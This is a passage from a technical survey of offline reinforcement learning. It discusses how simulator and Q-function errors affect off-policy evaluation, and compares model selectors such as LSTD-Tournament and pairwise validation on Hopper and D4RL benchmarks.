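A neural network trained on the log can be accurate in the states the log covers and wrong in others. If two such networks differ only in states the log doesn't cover, the score can't distinguish them.

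Whether an error is global or local depends on how the simulator is built. In the map example, the wind grows in proportion to height. A simulator with a single unknown wind coefficient could learn it from data at the bottom of the map and predict correctly at the top, while one that copies nearby transitions could not use that data to predict the wind at the top. But if the wind stopped growing halfway up, the first simulator would be wrong above that point, and a log from the bottom of the map wouldn't show the error.

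### From one-step errors to the return

An exact formula connects a simulator's one-step errors to its error in the return. Let $\hat J$, $\hat R$, $\hat P$ and $\hat V^\pi$ be the return, rewards, dynamics and state values in the simulator. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, give the formula as

$$J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[b^\pi(s,a)\big],$$

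$$b^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) - \hat R(s,a) + \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}[\hat V^\pi(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}[\hat V^\pi(s')]\Big).$$

To see why the formula holds, we can imagine running the target policy in the real environment for $t$ steps and in the simulator after that. With $t = 0$, the expected return is the simulator's estimate, and as $t$ grows it approaches the true return. Increasing $t$ by one replaces one simulated step with a real one, which changes the expected return by $\gamma^t$ times the average of $b^\pi$ at that step. Adding up these changes gives the formula.

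The average is over the states the target policy would visit and the actions it would take in the real environment, but the selector can measure errors only on the log. Suppose a simulator is perfect in every logged state, so its measured error is zero, but the target policy spends 20% of its time in an unlogged state where $b^\pi$ is 0.5. The average error is then 0.1, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ the return is wrong by 10 points.

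Jiang notes that the formula also holds if it averages over the states the policy visits in the simulator and uses the real value function in place of the simulated one. This version is useful because the team can see those states. If the simulated runs stay close to well-covered parts of the log and the simulator's predicted probabilities are accurate there, the estimated return is accurate. Runs that reach states unlike any in the log depend on predictions nobody has checked.

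### Long rollouts

Even a tiny error at each step can add up to a large one. The standard bound, known as the simulation lemma, assumes rewards between 0 and 1, a reward error of at most $\epsilon_R$, and next-state probabilities whose absolute differences sum to at most $\epsilon_T$. The error in the return is then at most

$$\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

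Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this exaggerates large errors, because it can count the same misplaced probability more than once. They replace it with the smallest bound possible under these assumptions,

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible return is 100. The table assumes correct rewards.

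| Probability misplaced at each step | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 5% | 495 | 83.2 |

In Lobel and Parr's worst case, the real environment stays in one state forever and gives a reward of 1 at every step. The simulator has a 1% chance at each step of moving to a state with no reward, which it never leaves. The difference is barely detectable in a single transition, but it halves the simulator's estimate of the return.

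Jiang argues that simulators do not deserve their reputation for compounding errors. If one-step error is measured as misplaced probability, averaged over the target policy's states, a simulator's return error grows only in proportion to the effective length of an episode, and almost all methods that learn from single transitions do at least as badly. The compounding problem comes from measuring one-step error as a distance. A deterministic simulator that is always a millimetre off has a small error by distance, but it gives the real next state zero probability, so $\epsilon_T$ takes its maximum value of 2 and the lemma gives almost no guarantee.

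Gottesman and colleagues give a distance-based error bound in which each step can multiply the existing error by a factor $L$ and add a new error. If each step adds one millimetre of error, the total after 50 steps is at most 10 millimetres for $L = 0.9$, 50 millimetres for $L = 1$, and about 1.2 metres for $L = 1.1$. So a simulator with an excellent one-step score can still be useless for long runs in an unstable system. Jiang also cites evidence that simulators trained on raw images can produce images the real system could never produce. The simulator then makes its next prediction from an image that no log contains, even if the log covers the target policy's real states well.

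*Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) replayed the actions from held-out robot recordings through learned simulators for 100 steps. One type of simulator looked fine at first but drifted noticeably in several recordings from about step 50. By step 100, its predictions were badly corrupted in all three recordings from one of the two benchmarks. This drift occurred even though the actions were the recorded ones, not those of a new policy.

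One response is to stop the rollout early and add an estimated value for the rest of the episode. Most methods that train policies in learned simulators stop after 1 to 20 steps, according to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025). That paper recommends longer rollouts because they discount errors in the estimated value more heavily. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 82% of any such error remains after 20 steps, compared with 13% after 200. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) makes rollouts of more than 100 steps practical by predicting the result of several actions at once, so the simulator takes its own predictions as input less often.

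Short rollouts can fail even in a perfect simulator. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned dynamics with the real ones and found that existing methods for training policies failed completely in most of the environments they tested. Some states could be reached only on the last step of a rollout, so the algorithm used their values but never corrected them, and the policy learned to head for states whose values were too high. Faulty rewards could not explain the resulting Q-values, which would have required rewards of around $10^8$, while the actual rewards stayed below 10. Evaluating a fixed policy doesn't involve searching for high values, but the value at the end of a short rollout can be just as unfounded.

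### Errors that cancel in a ranking

The simulation formula also shows when policies share an error, which leaves their ranking intact. For two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, subtracting one formula from the other gives the error in the predicted difference between their returns:

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}[b^{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi'}}[b^{\pi'}]\Big).$$

A one-step error that is the same in every state, such as overestimating each day's outcome by 0.05 points, cancels completely.

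Real errors vary from state to state, so they cancel only in part. Ariq and Ahmad split each policy's one-step error into a shared part $c(s,a)$ and a remainder of at most $\epsilon_\pi$ or $\epsilon_{\pi'}$. The error in the predicted difference is then at most

$$\frac{\epsilon_\pi + \epsilon_{\pi'} + \mathrm{span}(c)\,\mathrm{TV}(d^\pi, d^{\pi'})}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\mathrm{span}(c)$ is the gap between the largest and smallest shared errors, and TV is the share of time that one policy would have to spend differently to match the other. If the shared error ranges from 0 to 0.1, the remainders are at most 0.01, and the policies differ in 20% of their time, the bound is 4 points. Bounding the two returns separately would allow 22.

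In tests on two simulated robots, the errors cancelled substantially but unevenly. For policies saved at different points of the same training run, the error in the estimated difference between two policies was 67% of their combined separate errors on one robot and 11% on the other. On the first robot, errors cancelled slightly more for policies from different runs than for those from the same run, so similar training is an unreliable sign that errors will cancel.

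Much of this protection disappears when the data cover one candidate well and another poorly. Suppose the hospital in the two-environment example uses a simulator of the favourable environment when the unfavourable one is real. The prediction for rule A is correct, but the one for rule B is eight points too high. Since A's prediction has no matching error to cancel B's, the hospital picks B, the worse rule.

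## A controlled experiment: the same selectors under good and poor coverage

Small examples can show that a selector may fail, but not how it compares with other selectors on a realistic problem. Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared model-free and model-based selectors on a simulated robot, first with logs that covered the target policies fairly well and then with logs that covered them poorly. In October 2026, van der Laan and colleagues reran much of the experiment on the same data and added their own selectors.

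### The robot and its simulators

The robot, called Hopper, is a single leg that earns reward for moving forward without falling over. It is a standard test problem in reinforcement learning, and its physics normally has no randomness.

Earlier tests of selectors often used FQE to produce the candidate Q-functions. Liu, Zhao and colleagues object that FQE gives the experimenter little control over the candidates' quality and that its training is unstable. In their preliminary work, it often diverged on policies from one popular training algorithm. They instead create candidate simulators by changing one setting in Hopper's physics. Each simulator predicts a target policy's return and implies a Q-function, so model-free and model-based selectors can choose from the same candidates.

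Each grid has 15 simulators, which vary in gravity and noise level. A random force pushes the robot at every step, drawn from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the noise level.

| | Gravity | Noise level | Simulators that serve as the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity grid | −51 to −9, in steps of 3 | 100 | −51, −30 and −9 |
| Noise grid | −30 | 10 to 100, in steps of about 6.4 | 10, 55 and 100 |

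In each test, one simulator serves as the real environment. It generates the log and determines the true returns, and it also stays on the list of candidates. Earth's gravity is about −9.8 on this scale, so most of these robots are far heavier than they would be on Earth.

The target policies come from a single training run at gravity −30 and noise level 32, using the deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) algorithm. Liu, Zhao and colleagues saved 15 versions of the policy during training and used the first ten as targets. They checked that the returns differed enough between policies and between simulators. If all the simulators had predicted similar returns, even a random choice would have been accurate.

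For each of the 3,200 transitions in a log, a model-free selector needs only two numbers from a candidate: the value of the logged state and action, and the value of the next state when the target policy chooses the action. Liu, Zhao and colleagues calculate these numbers by simulation, so they don't have to train a network. They start the simulator in the required state, run the target policy for up to 1,024 steps, and average the returns of 128 runs. For 15 simulators and one target policy, this takes about 12 million runs. They saved the results, which let van der Laan and colleagues test new selectors without repeating the simulations.

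Each selector chooses a simulator separately for each target policy. Its error is the absolute difference between the policy's return in the chosen simulator and its true return, averaged over the ten policies. The baseline picks uniformly at random from the same simulators.

This baseline is harder to beat in some environments than in others. A random pick is on average seven steps (21 units of gravity) from the real environment when that environment is at one end of a grid, and 3.7 steps (about 11 units) when it is in the middle. If returns changed steadily with gravity, random choice would do almost twice as badly at the ends, but the actual returns change less regularly.

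### Two kinds of log

To make a log with good coverage, Liu, Zhao and colleagues randomized one of the 15 saved policies. At each step, it takes its usual action with probability 0.7 and otherwise adds random noise to that action. This policy tends to move the robot in ways similar to the target policies because it comes from the same training run.

The logs with poor coverage came from policies trained by running DDPG again with a different network design, at gravity −60 and noise level 100. No simulator in either grid has gravity that strong. These policies learned to move a robot twice as heavy as the one the target policies trained on.

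Liu, Zhao and colleagues describe the difference in coverage by how they made the policies, and don't give a coverage ratio. A ratio would be of little use here because the target policies are deterministic and the robot's actions are continuous. A log from another policy rarely contains exactly the action that a target policy would take, so the ratio would generally be infinite even for the good logs, which are still informative because similar actions have similar effects.

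Coverage is probably not equally poor in all the environments. A policy trained at gravity −60 meets similar conditions at −51, but at −9 the robot weighs less than a sixth of what it did in training. Each real environment also has its own behaviour policy. In the good logs, for example, the first saved policy collects the data at one end of a grid, the eighth in the middle and the last at the other end. If a selector does well at one gravity and badly at another, either the gravity or the behaviour policy could be responsible. Comparing the good and poor logs within a single environment is safer, because the simulators, target policies and log size are then the same.

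### Results with good coverage

The main comparison included LSTD-Tournament, squared TD error, BVFT, the plain average of the TD errors, and the "naive" model-based selector, which picks the simulator whose one-step predictions are closest to the logged states. LSTD-Tournament performed well throughout. Other selectors sometimes beat it in one environment but did very badly when the real environment changed.

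The naive selector did poorly when the real environment was very noisy, because its score is biased towards simulators with little noise. The least noisy simulator on the grid matches the real environment when the real noise level is 10, but is the furthest from it when the real level is 100.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested their more elaborate model-based selectors separately because they require so much computation. The test used six target policies and five simulators per grid, with gravity from −36 to −24 or noise from 10 to 100. It included the regression-based and sign-flip selectors described earlier, plus a third that subtracts the smallest regression loss achieved by any simulator's backup from the squared TD error. That loss estimates how much of the squared TD error comes from random transitions.

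They expected these selectors to do better than the naive one where it failed badly, and the selectors mostly did. They also expected these selectors to beat the model-free ones, because the model-based selectors have more information and the true simulator was on the list, as their guarantees require. Instead, the model-free LSTD-Tournament was more robust and generally more accurate.

Noise in the simulated values is one possible reason. LSTD-Tournament averages products of values and TD errors over the log. If the runs for the two factors are independent, the simulation errors average out, and the basic method would work with even one run per value, given enough transitions. The regression-based selector squares the difference between two simulated averages, so the errors add up. If the returns from a state have a standard deviation of 40, an average of 128 runs has a standard error of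 about 3.5, and two independent averages of the same quantity have an expected squared difference of 25. Noisier simulators would probably have more variable returns and so receive a larger penalty. Liu, Zhao and colleagues point out LSTD-Tournament's advantage with few runs, but they didn't test whether it explains the surprising result.

Two smaller tests reused the saved values, so they took little extra compute. The first tested whether selection is harder when the candidates are similar or when they are different. The real noise level was 55, and the selector chose among the true simulator and two alternatives, one with less noise and one with more. Errors were largest when the alternatives were a moderate distance from the truth. With alternatives at about 49 and 61, any choice was nearly right, and with alternatives at 10 and 100, the selectors could tell the candidates apart. Random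 choice did not follow this pattern, because making the candidates easier to distinguish does not improve it.

The second test removed the true simulator. The real noise level was 10, and the five candidates moved up the grid from 10–36 to 74–100. Errors rose similarly for every selector. Some of this increase was unavoidable because even the best candidate was further from the truth. This result is no reason to prefer any one selector when every simulator is wrong, which is usually the case in practice.

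### Results with poor coverage

With the poor logs, no selector did well in every environment.

The naive selector did very well on the gravity grid, despite having almost no data on what the target policies would do. It failed catastrophically on the noise grid, as it had in a noisy environment with good logs.

LSTD-Tournament was still the most reliable method overall, but it did worse than random in one of the three gravity environments. It had performed well on the same grid with good logs, so the change of logs is the natural explanation.

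A selector that does consistently worse than random must favor the wrong simulators. LSTD-Tournament could do this in either of the two ways described earlier. TD errors can cancel when the log has the wrong proportions of states, and the scaled version used in the main tests can go wrong when the log misses a rare state. Liu, Zhao and colleagues didn't investigate whether either was responsible.

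A single result below random is also weak evidence of a general tendency. A selector that was no better than random in some environment would fall below the baseline about half the time by chance, and the ten target policies in an environment share one log. Liu, Zhao and colleagues estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means resampling the original log with replacement. This avoids having to simulate values for fresh logs, but if the original 3,200 transitions miss an important state, every resample misses it too. The reported uncertainty therefore doesn't include the chance that another log from the same policy would have led to a different choice.

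The result shows that a selector with a theoretical guarantee can do worse than random on an ordinary test problem, even when the true simulator is among the candidates. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because its error bound can be too large to rule out a bad choice.

When a team's simulators differ only in gravity, these results favour one-step prediction, even if the log comes from a very different policy. They are less useful when the simulators differ in both gravity and noise, because each grid varies only one setting.

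### Adding data from the target policy

Another test varied coverage gradually. For a single target policy on the gravity grid, Liu, Zhao and colleagues collected one log with that policy and another with a policy that covered it poorly, then mixed the two logs in different proportions. Most selectors became more accurate as the share of target-policy data increased.

Theory suggests that the first few percent of data from the target policy should matter most. If a share $\lambda$ of the log comes from the target policy, each state-action pair's share of the log is at least $\lambda$ times its share under that policy. Ignoring discounting, the coverage ratio is then at most $1/\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.1 caps a previously unbounded ratio at 10, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 only lowers the cap from 2 to 1. In a log of 3,200 transitions, a share of 0.1 is 320 transitions.

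This is the most direct evidence in the experiment that coverage itself matters, because the simulators, the target policy and the size of the log stay fixed while the mixture changes. The result doesn't help a team that can't try the target policy at all, but it suggests that a short trial of a candidate could improve selection by more than the trial's share of the data would imply.

### The 2026 rerun

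In their NeurIPS abstract, Liu, Zhao and colleagues call LSTD-Tournament's performance promising. Van der Laan and colleagues tested that claim more closely. They used the released logs, simulated values and true returns, and drew 96 new bootstrap samples for each case. A case is one target policy in one real environment, and the two grids together contain 60 cases with good logs and 60 with poor ones.

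They compared their own method, pairwise Bellman validation, with squared TD error and two versions of LSTD-Tournament. The normalized version of LSTD-Tournament is the scaled version from the original experiment. The table gives the mean absolute error in the predicted return, in Hopper's original reward units.

| Selector | Good logs | Poor logs | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise validation | 1.78 | 5.26 | 3.0 times |
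| Pairwise validation with importance weights | 2.31 | 5.25 | 2.3 times |
| LSTD-Tournament, unnormalized | 2.46 | 6.50 | 2.6 times |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalized | 3.09 | 8.04 | 2.6 times |
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 1.8 times |

Poor coverage increased every selector's error, but the choice of selector mattered about as much as the choice of log. Pairwise validation and unnormalized LSTD-Tournament had smaller errors on the poor logs than squared TD error had on the good logs. Squared TD error had the largest absolute increase, 5.27 points, and the smallest proportional increase only because its error was already high on the good logs.

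Some individual errors are much larger than the averages. Van der Laan and colleagues also report the root-mean-square error of the predicted values for individual starting states, which gives large errors more weight. For pairwise validation, it is 4.22 on the good logs and 10.28 on the poor ones, each at least about twice the mean error. As a rough illustration, the mean and root-mean-square errors on the good logs would both arise if 18% of the predictions were wrong by 10 points and the rest were exact. Those on the poor logs would arise if 26% were wrong by 20 points and the rest were exact. The real errors surely don't follow such a simple pattern, but poor coverage seems to have made large errors both more common and more severe.

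The normalized LSTD-Tournament had a larger average error than the unnormalized one with both kinds of log. This fits the theoretical concern about scaling, and the version used in the original poor-coverage test may explain part of LSTD-Tournament's trouble there. But in the smaller test with five simulators, the normalized version had the smaller error, 1.36 compared with 1.89.

Pairwise validation also had the lowest error in that smaller test, at 1.25. Van der Laan and colleagues left out the regression-based and sign-flip selectors, so the only evidence that these do no better than LSTD-Tournament is from the original experiment.

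### How certain the differences are

Van der Laan and colleagues calculated the difference in error between each pair of methods on the same cases, with a 95% interval. A negative difference means pairwise validation had the lower error.

| Pairwise validation compared with | Good logs | Poor logs |
|---|---|---|
| LSTD-Tournament, unnormalized | −0.69 (−1.15 to −0.21) | −1.24 (−3.60 to 0.34) |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalized | −1.32 (−3.52 to −0.05) | −2.78 (−5.49 to −0.29) |

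With good logs, pairwise validation beats the unnormalized version and only just beats the normalized one. With poor logs, its lead over the normalized version is clearer, but the interval for its lead over the unnormalized version includes zero. On the root-mean-square measure, that lead is 1.92 (interval 0.32 to 3.90), so the advantage may come mainly from avoiding very large errors.

The intervals are wide because they depend on only six combinations of grid and real environment. van der Laan and colleagues resampled these six groups whole, which is sensible because cases in the same environment share a log. A resample of six groups leaves out any particular one about a third of the time, so a single unusual environment can move the result considerably. The intervals also treat the candidates and the true returns as fixed, so they give little information about how the methods would compare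 on another robot.

### The zero comparator and the penalty

Pairwise validation compares each candidate with the zero function as well as with the other candidates. Removing the zero function raises the error on the poor logs from 5.26 to 6.33, close to the 6.50 of unnormalized LSTD-Tournament, but barely changes it on the good logs, from 1.78 to 1.79.

Most of the method's advantage over unnormalized LSTD-Tournament on the poor logs therefore depends on this one addition. Comparing a candidate with zero means multiplying its TD errors by its own values, which LSTD-Tournament already does. This plausibly helps because the simulators make similar predictions for the few kinds of state in a poor log. The differences between candidates would then be small and noisy, while the values would still be large enough to expose an error.

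van der Laan and colleagues say they included the zero function partly because it improved performance in their experiments. The figure of 5.26 is therefore not a fully independent test of the method, since the same benchmark that produced it also supported a choice in the method's design. The effect of the zero function on new problems with poor coverage is uncertain.

Removing the penalty that limits the influence of very inaccurate comparisons increased the error from 1.78 to 2.15 on the good logs and from 5.26 to 5.66 on the poor ones. Even with the true simulator on the list, the penalty seems to help a little at 3,200 transitions, though most of the intervals for these comparisons include zero.

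### Why importance weights made so little difference

On the poor logs, importance weights barely changed the error of pairwise validation, though in theory they should help when the log has the wrong proportions of states. The error went from 5.26 to 5.25, or to 5.27 with a stronger version of the weights. On the good logs, weighting raised the error from 1.78 to 2.31, or to 3.47 with the stronger weights.

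The weighted method had an advantage in this comparison because it used extra data to estimate the weights. The original files for the poorly covering policies were no longer available, so van der Laan and colleagues reconstructed those policies and collected new data with them. Any mismatch between the original and reconstructed policies would make the weights less accurate.

They kept the weights stable by discarding sets of weights with a very low effective sample size, capping the remaining ratios at 50, and tempering them, but these measures also limited what weighting could do. At the main setting, tempering takes the fifth root, so a record at the cap counts only about 2.2 times as much as a record with a ratio of 1. With the stronger weights it counts about seven times as much, but the result on the poor logs was still no better. The simplest explanation is that these logs lacked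 relevant records for the weights to emphasize.

A further Hopper test supports that explanation, though not conclusively. van der Laan and colleagues collected new logs by choosing one of the ten target policies at random at the start of each episode and following it to the end. Each target policy generated about a tenth of the episodes, so the logs contained some relevant records for every policy. The candidates were 60 Q-functions trained with FQE. With 3,200 transitions for validation, weighting lowered the error of pairwise validation from 16.61 to 12.85. The weighted method had the lowest average error at every sample size shown. But the interval for its improvement over the unweighted method runs from 11.16 points better to 1.04 points worse, so the benefit is uncertain even with this better coverage.

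The errors in this test are much larger than on the original grids, although the coverage is better than in the poor logs. The candidates are different, and none is guaranteed to be correct. Every list in the main experiment included the right answer, so the error of 5.26 on the poor logs may be optimistic for a team that trains its Q-functions.

### Prediction error is not regret

Both experiments test only the secondary task, predicting each policy's return. They don't measure how good a policy the team would end up choosing.

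The difference could matter a lot for the naive selector, which chooses the same simulator for all ten policies because its score doesn't involve the target policy. If that simulator has too little noise, it may overestimate every policy's value. LSTD-Tournament can choose a different simulator for each policy, since its score depends on the policy being evaluated. The table gives an invented example with two policies.

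| | Policy A | Policy B | Mean error | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 60 | 50 | | A |
| One quiet simulator for both | 90 | 75 | 27.5 | A |
| A different simulator for each | 60 | 65 | 7.5 | B |

The selector with the larger error leads to the better choice. So the naive selector's catastrophic errors on the noise grid might harm the choice of policy less than they appear to, although noise could also affect some policies far more than others and change their order. For the same reason, LSTD-Tournament's worse-than-random result doesn't establish that it would choose a worse policy than a random draw.

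The size of the errors is also hard to interpret, because the rerun's tables give the Hopper errors in raw reward units without the spread of returns. An error of 5.26 units could be harmless if the target policies' returns differ by 100 units, or decisive if they differ by five. The tables also leave out random choice and the naive selector, so readers can't tell how often the other methods did worse than random, or whether the naive selector would still have been the best choice on the gravity grid.

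The files that van der Laan and colleagues reused contain the return of every target policy in every simulator, along with the true returns. Anyone with those files could use each selector to choose simulators, pick the policy with the highest predicted return, and compare that policy's regret with that of a random choice.

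## Benchmarks with learned evaluators: robot control, simulated patients and world models

On the main Hopper grids, the true simulator was one of the candidate simulators, but teams that train their evaluators on a log can't assume it will be. All their Q-functions and simulators may be wrong, and because they learn from the same records, they may be wrong about the same states. Researchers study this case on problems they can simulate. They train the evaluators only on a log, then run every candidate policy in the original simulator to find its true return.

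### Different policies, but no missing actions

*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* compared 33 OPE methods in eight environments, from small graphs to an Atari racing game. Its experiments varied episode length and the difference between the behaviour and target policies. Every policy could take any action in any state, so relevant records could be rare, but the behaviour policy always had some chance of producing them.

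No method was best throughout. Importance sampling did especially badly on long episodes, because it multiplies in another weight at every step. Weighted importance sampling, though biased, tended to be more accurate than the unbiased version. The best variant weighted each reward only by the decisions made up to that point.

FQE was the best method when data was scarce. An extension of FQE that looks several steps ahead in each update did particularly well with more data, but it needed a lot of computation in complex environments. For long episodes and very different policies, reweighting the records by an estimated coverage ratio for each state was a strong alternative. This worked well when the researchers could list the states in a table. When the states were images, the method needed a formula for how similar two images are, which is hard to choose well, and other methods could do better.

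These experiments scored each method by its squared error on one target policy at a time. They don't show which method would pick the best policy from a list, or how the methods perform when the log has no records of the actions a candidate would take. The benchmark that Fu and colleagues published in 2021 addresses both.

### Ranking policies in the 2021 benchmark

Fu and colleagues supplied 10 to 96 candidate policies for each task and ran each policy for at least 1,000 episodes to measure its true return. Their tasks come from two collections of logs, RL Unplugged and D4RL, which differ in coverage.

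The RL Unplugged logs record agents throughout their training, so they contain both successes and failures. Fu and colleagues trained the candidate policies on these same logs, so the candidates should mostly encounter situations that the logs cover. The D4RL logs come from more varied sources, including random actions, human demonstrations and single policies at a fixed level of skill. Most of the D4RL candidates learned by acting in the environment rather than from the logs, so a log may contain few examples of what they would do.

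The evaluators included two versions of FQE, one predicting the average return and the other its whole distribution. Fu and colleagues also trained two neural-network simulators to maximize the likelihood of the logged transitions. One predicts all the variables of the next state at once. The other is autoregressive, meaning it predicts them one at a time, using the earlier predictions for the later ones. The table gives their rank correlations on the nine RL Unplugged tasks.

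| Task | FQE, average | FQE, distribution | Simulator, all at once | Simulator, autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Cheetah run | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Finger turn | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| Fish swim | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Humanoid run | −0.02 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Walker stand | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Walker walk | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
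| Insert ball | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.06 | −0.33 |
| Insert peg | −0.48 | −0.23 | −0.56 | 0.47 |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

The autoregressive simulator had the best median and also produced the best shortlists of five policies. Its shortlists had a median normalized regret of 0.04, compared with 0.11 for distributional FQE, 0.24 for the other simulator and 0.30 for ordinary FQE.

All the clearly negative correlations in the table come from the two insertion tasks. Fu and colleagues plotted estimated against true returns for several tasks, including these two. Where distributional FQE ranked policies less accurately than the autoregressive simulator, as in the peg task, it severely overestimated poor policies, so its errors favour bad policies. Where the simulator was less accurate, as in the ball task, it gave all the policies similar values, which makes its choice among them close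 to arbitrary.

The result for ordinary FQE on the humanoid shows that policy selection can be much worse than the correlation suggests. Its correlation was −0.02, about the average for a random ranking, but its shortlist of five had a normalized regret of 0.99, so all five policies were almost as bad as the worst candidate. If the candidates' returns were evenly spread, the best of five policies drawn at random would have an average regret of about 0.17. Even if half the candidates were that bad, all five policies in a random shortlist would be that bad only about 3% of the time.

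Four other methods reweight logged rewards. Besides importance sampling, Fu and colleagues tested DICE and the variational power method, which estimate coverage ratios, and a doubly robust method, which combines importance sampling with FQE. These are all their negative correlations on the same nine tasks:

| Method | Negative rank correlations | Median over nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Insert ball −0.72, finger −0.45, insert peg −0.25, cartpole −0.23, fish −0.17, cheetah −0.01 | −0.17 |
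| DICE | Walker walk −0.58, insert peg −0.35, finger −0.22, cartpole −0.16, walker stand −0.11, humanoid −0.10 | −0.11 |
| Variational power method | Walker stand −0.35, finger −0.25, walker walk −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Doubly robust | Insert peg −0.47, humanoid −0.03 | 0.55 |

Of the 72 correlations, 22 are negative, and 15 of those come from importance sampling, DICE and the variational power method. The standard deviations are mostly around 0.1, so the negative values closest to zero are consistent with a random ranking. The correlation of −0.72 is not, and neither are the results for the peg task, where six of the eight methods ranked the policies partly in reverse.

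Fu and colleagues were surprised that DICE and the variational power method did so badly, because both had shown promise elsewhere. They suggest that the cause is the relationship between the logged data and the candidate policies. In their experience, every method works better when the behaviour policy is a noisy version of the target policy, but the RL Unplugged logs mix agents from all stages of training. Even so, importance sampling had a correlation of 0.91 on the humanoid, far higher than ordinary FQE.

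Since these logs were meant to give good coverage, poor coverage may not explain all the failures. But a log can cover some policies much better than others, even when all of them learned from it. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* found this pattern in 2020 among candidates from three training algorithms. FQE had a rank correlation above 0.9 on most tasks for behaviour cloning, which imitates the log, and for critic-regularized regression, which also keeps a policy close to it. For D4PG, which lets policies move further from the log, the correlation was quite low on the hardest tasks. Mixing D4PG policies with the others made the whole list hard to rank. Even so, choosing among D4PG policies by FQE was usually better than taking the one with the median value.

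### Which D4RL logs caused trouble

Fu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.69 on RL Unplugged and 0.25 on D4RL. The tasks and candidate policies also differ, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of coverage alone. FQE still had the lowest absolute error and the lowest regret on D4RL, but importance sampling and the doubly robust method ranked the policies better. In mazes that a four-legged robot had to navigate, only importance sampling had correlations consistently above zero.

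For most tasks, D4RL has several logs of the same robot, and the candidate policies range from random to expert. One might expect expert logs to make evaluation harder because they show little of what happens under poor policies. The table compares FQE's mean absolute error on expert logs with its error on other logs. The tasks use different reward scales, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

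| Task | Expert log | Other logs |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 583 | 319 to 410 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,031 | 938 to 1,211 |
| Hopper | 282 | 261 to 283 |
| Robot hand, opening a door | 1,343 | 389 to 438 |
| Robot hand, moving a ball | 1,351 | 439 to 593 |
| Robot hand, hammering a nail | 2,950 | 5,415 to 6,000 |
| Robot hand, twirling a pen | 1,057 | 1,232 to 2,872 |

The expert log was by far the worst for the ant, door and ball tasks, but the best for the nail and pen tasks. For Hopper and HalfCheetah, the choice of log made little difference. So a label such as "expert" is a poor guide to whether FQE will work. Regret also depended heavily on the log, and Fu and colleagues found no method that was reliably robust to a change of log.

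*Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested how well FQE ranks D4RL policies, using 20 policies for each of 32 tasks. FQE's estimates correlated negatively with the true returns in 15 tasks, and the average correlation was 0.01. Random scores would give a negative correlation in about 16 tasks and an average near zero, so FQE did about as well as chance overall. The paper attributes the negative correlations to overestimation. Adding a penalty designed to limit overestimation reduced the number of tasks with negative correlations to four and raised the average correlation to 0.37.

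The D4RL policies are still used as a test. For example, *STITCH-OPE* (2025) compares a newer kind of learned simulator with FQE and importance sampling, using ten policies per robot and episodes of 768 steps.

### When more validation data doesn't help

In 2026, van der Laan and colleagues applied newer selectors to the benchmark's four walking robots. Each robot has five D4RL logs and 11 target policies, which gives 220 cases. For each case, they trained 60 Q-functions with FQE, using four network designs, three learning rates and five stopping points. Each selector then picked one of the 60 to predict the target policy's return.

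The candidates differed in training length as well as in random details. Training stopped after between 50 and 800 rounds, with $\gamma = 0.99$. If a Q-function starts at zero and the reward is the same at every step, 50 rounds of FQE without error recover only about 39% of the true value, while 800 recover nearly all of it. But longer training also gives errors in poorly covered states more time to grow, so the longest run isn't necessarily the best.

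The table gives the mean error in the predicted return, as a fraction of the gap between the robot's best and worst policies.

| Selector | 3,200 validation transitions | 51,200 validation transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise validation | 0.599 | 0.601 |
| Pairwise validation with importance weights | 0.598 | 0.604 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalized | 0.597 | 0.593 |
| LSTD-Tournament, unnormalized | 0.587 | 0.582 |
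| Squared TD error | 0.733 | 0.744 |

Sixteen times as much validation data made almost no difference. The errors are also very large. Always guessing the midpoint between the best and worst returns would give an error of at most 0.5, and an average error of only 0.27 if the 11 returns were evenly spaced. A team can't make that guess because it doesn't know the range, and the guess would be useless for choosing a policy. But a selected Q-function with larger errors than this is a poor guide to how well a policy will perform.

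Pairwise validation clearly beat squared TD error, as it did on the Hopper grids, but it no longer beat LSTD-Tournament. The unnormalized LSTD-Tournament was more accurate by 0.012 (95% interval: 0 to 0.026). That difference is small relative to an error of about 0.6, so the choice among these selectors hardly mattered.

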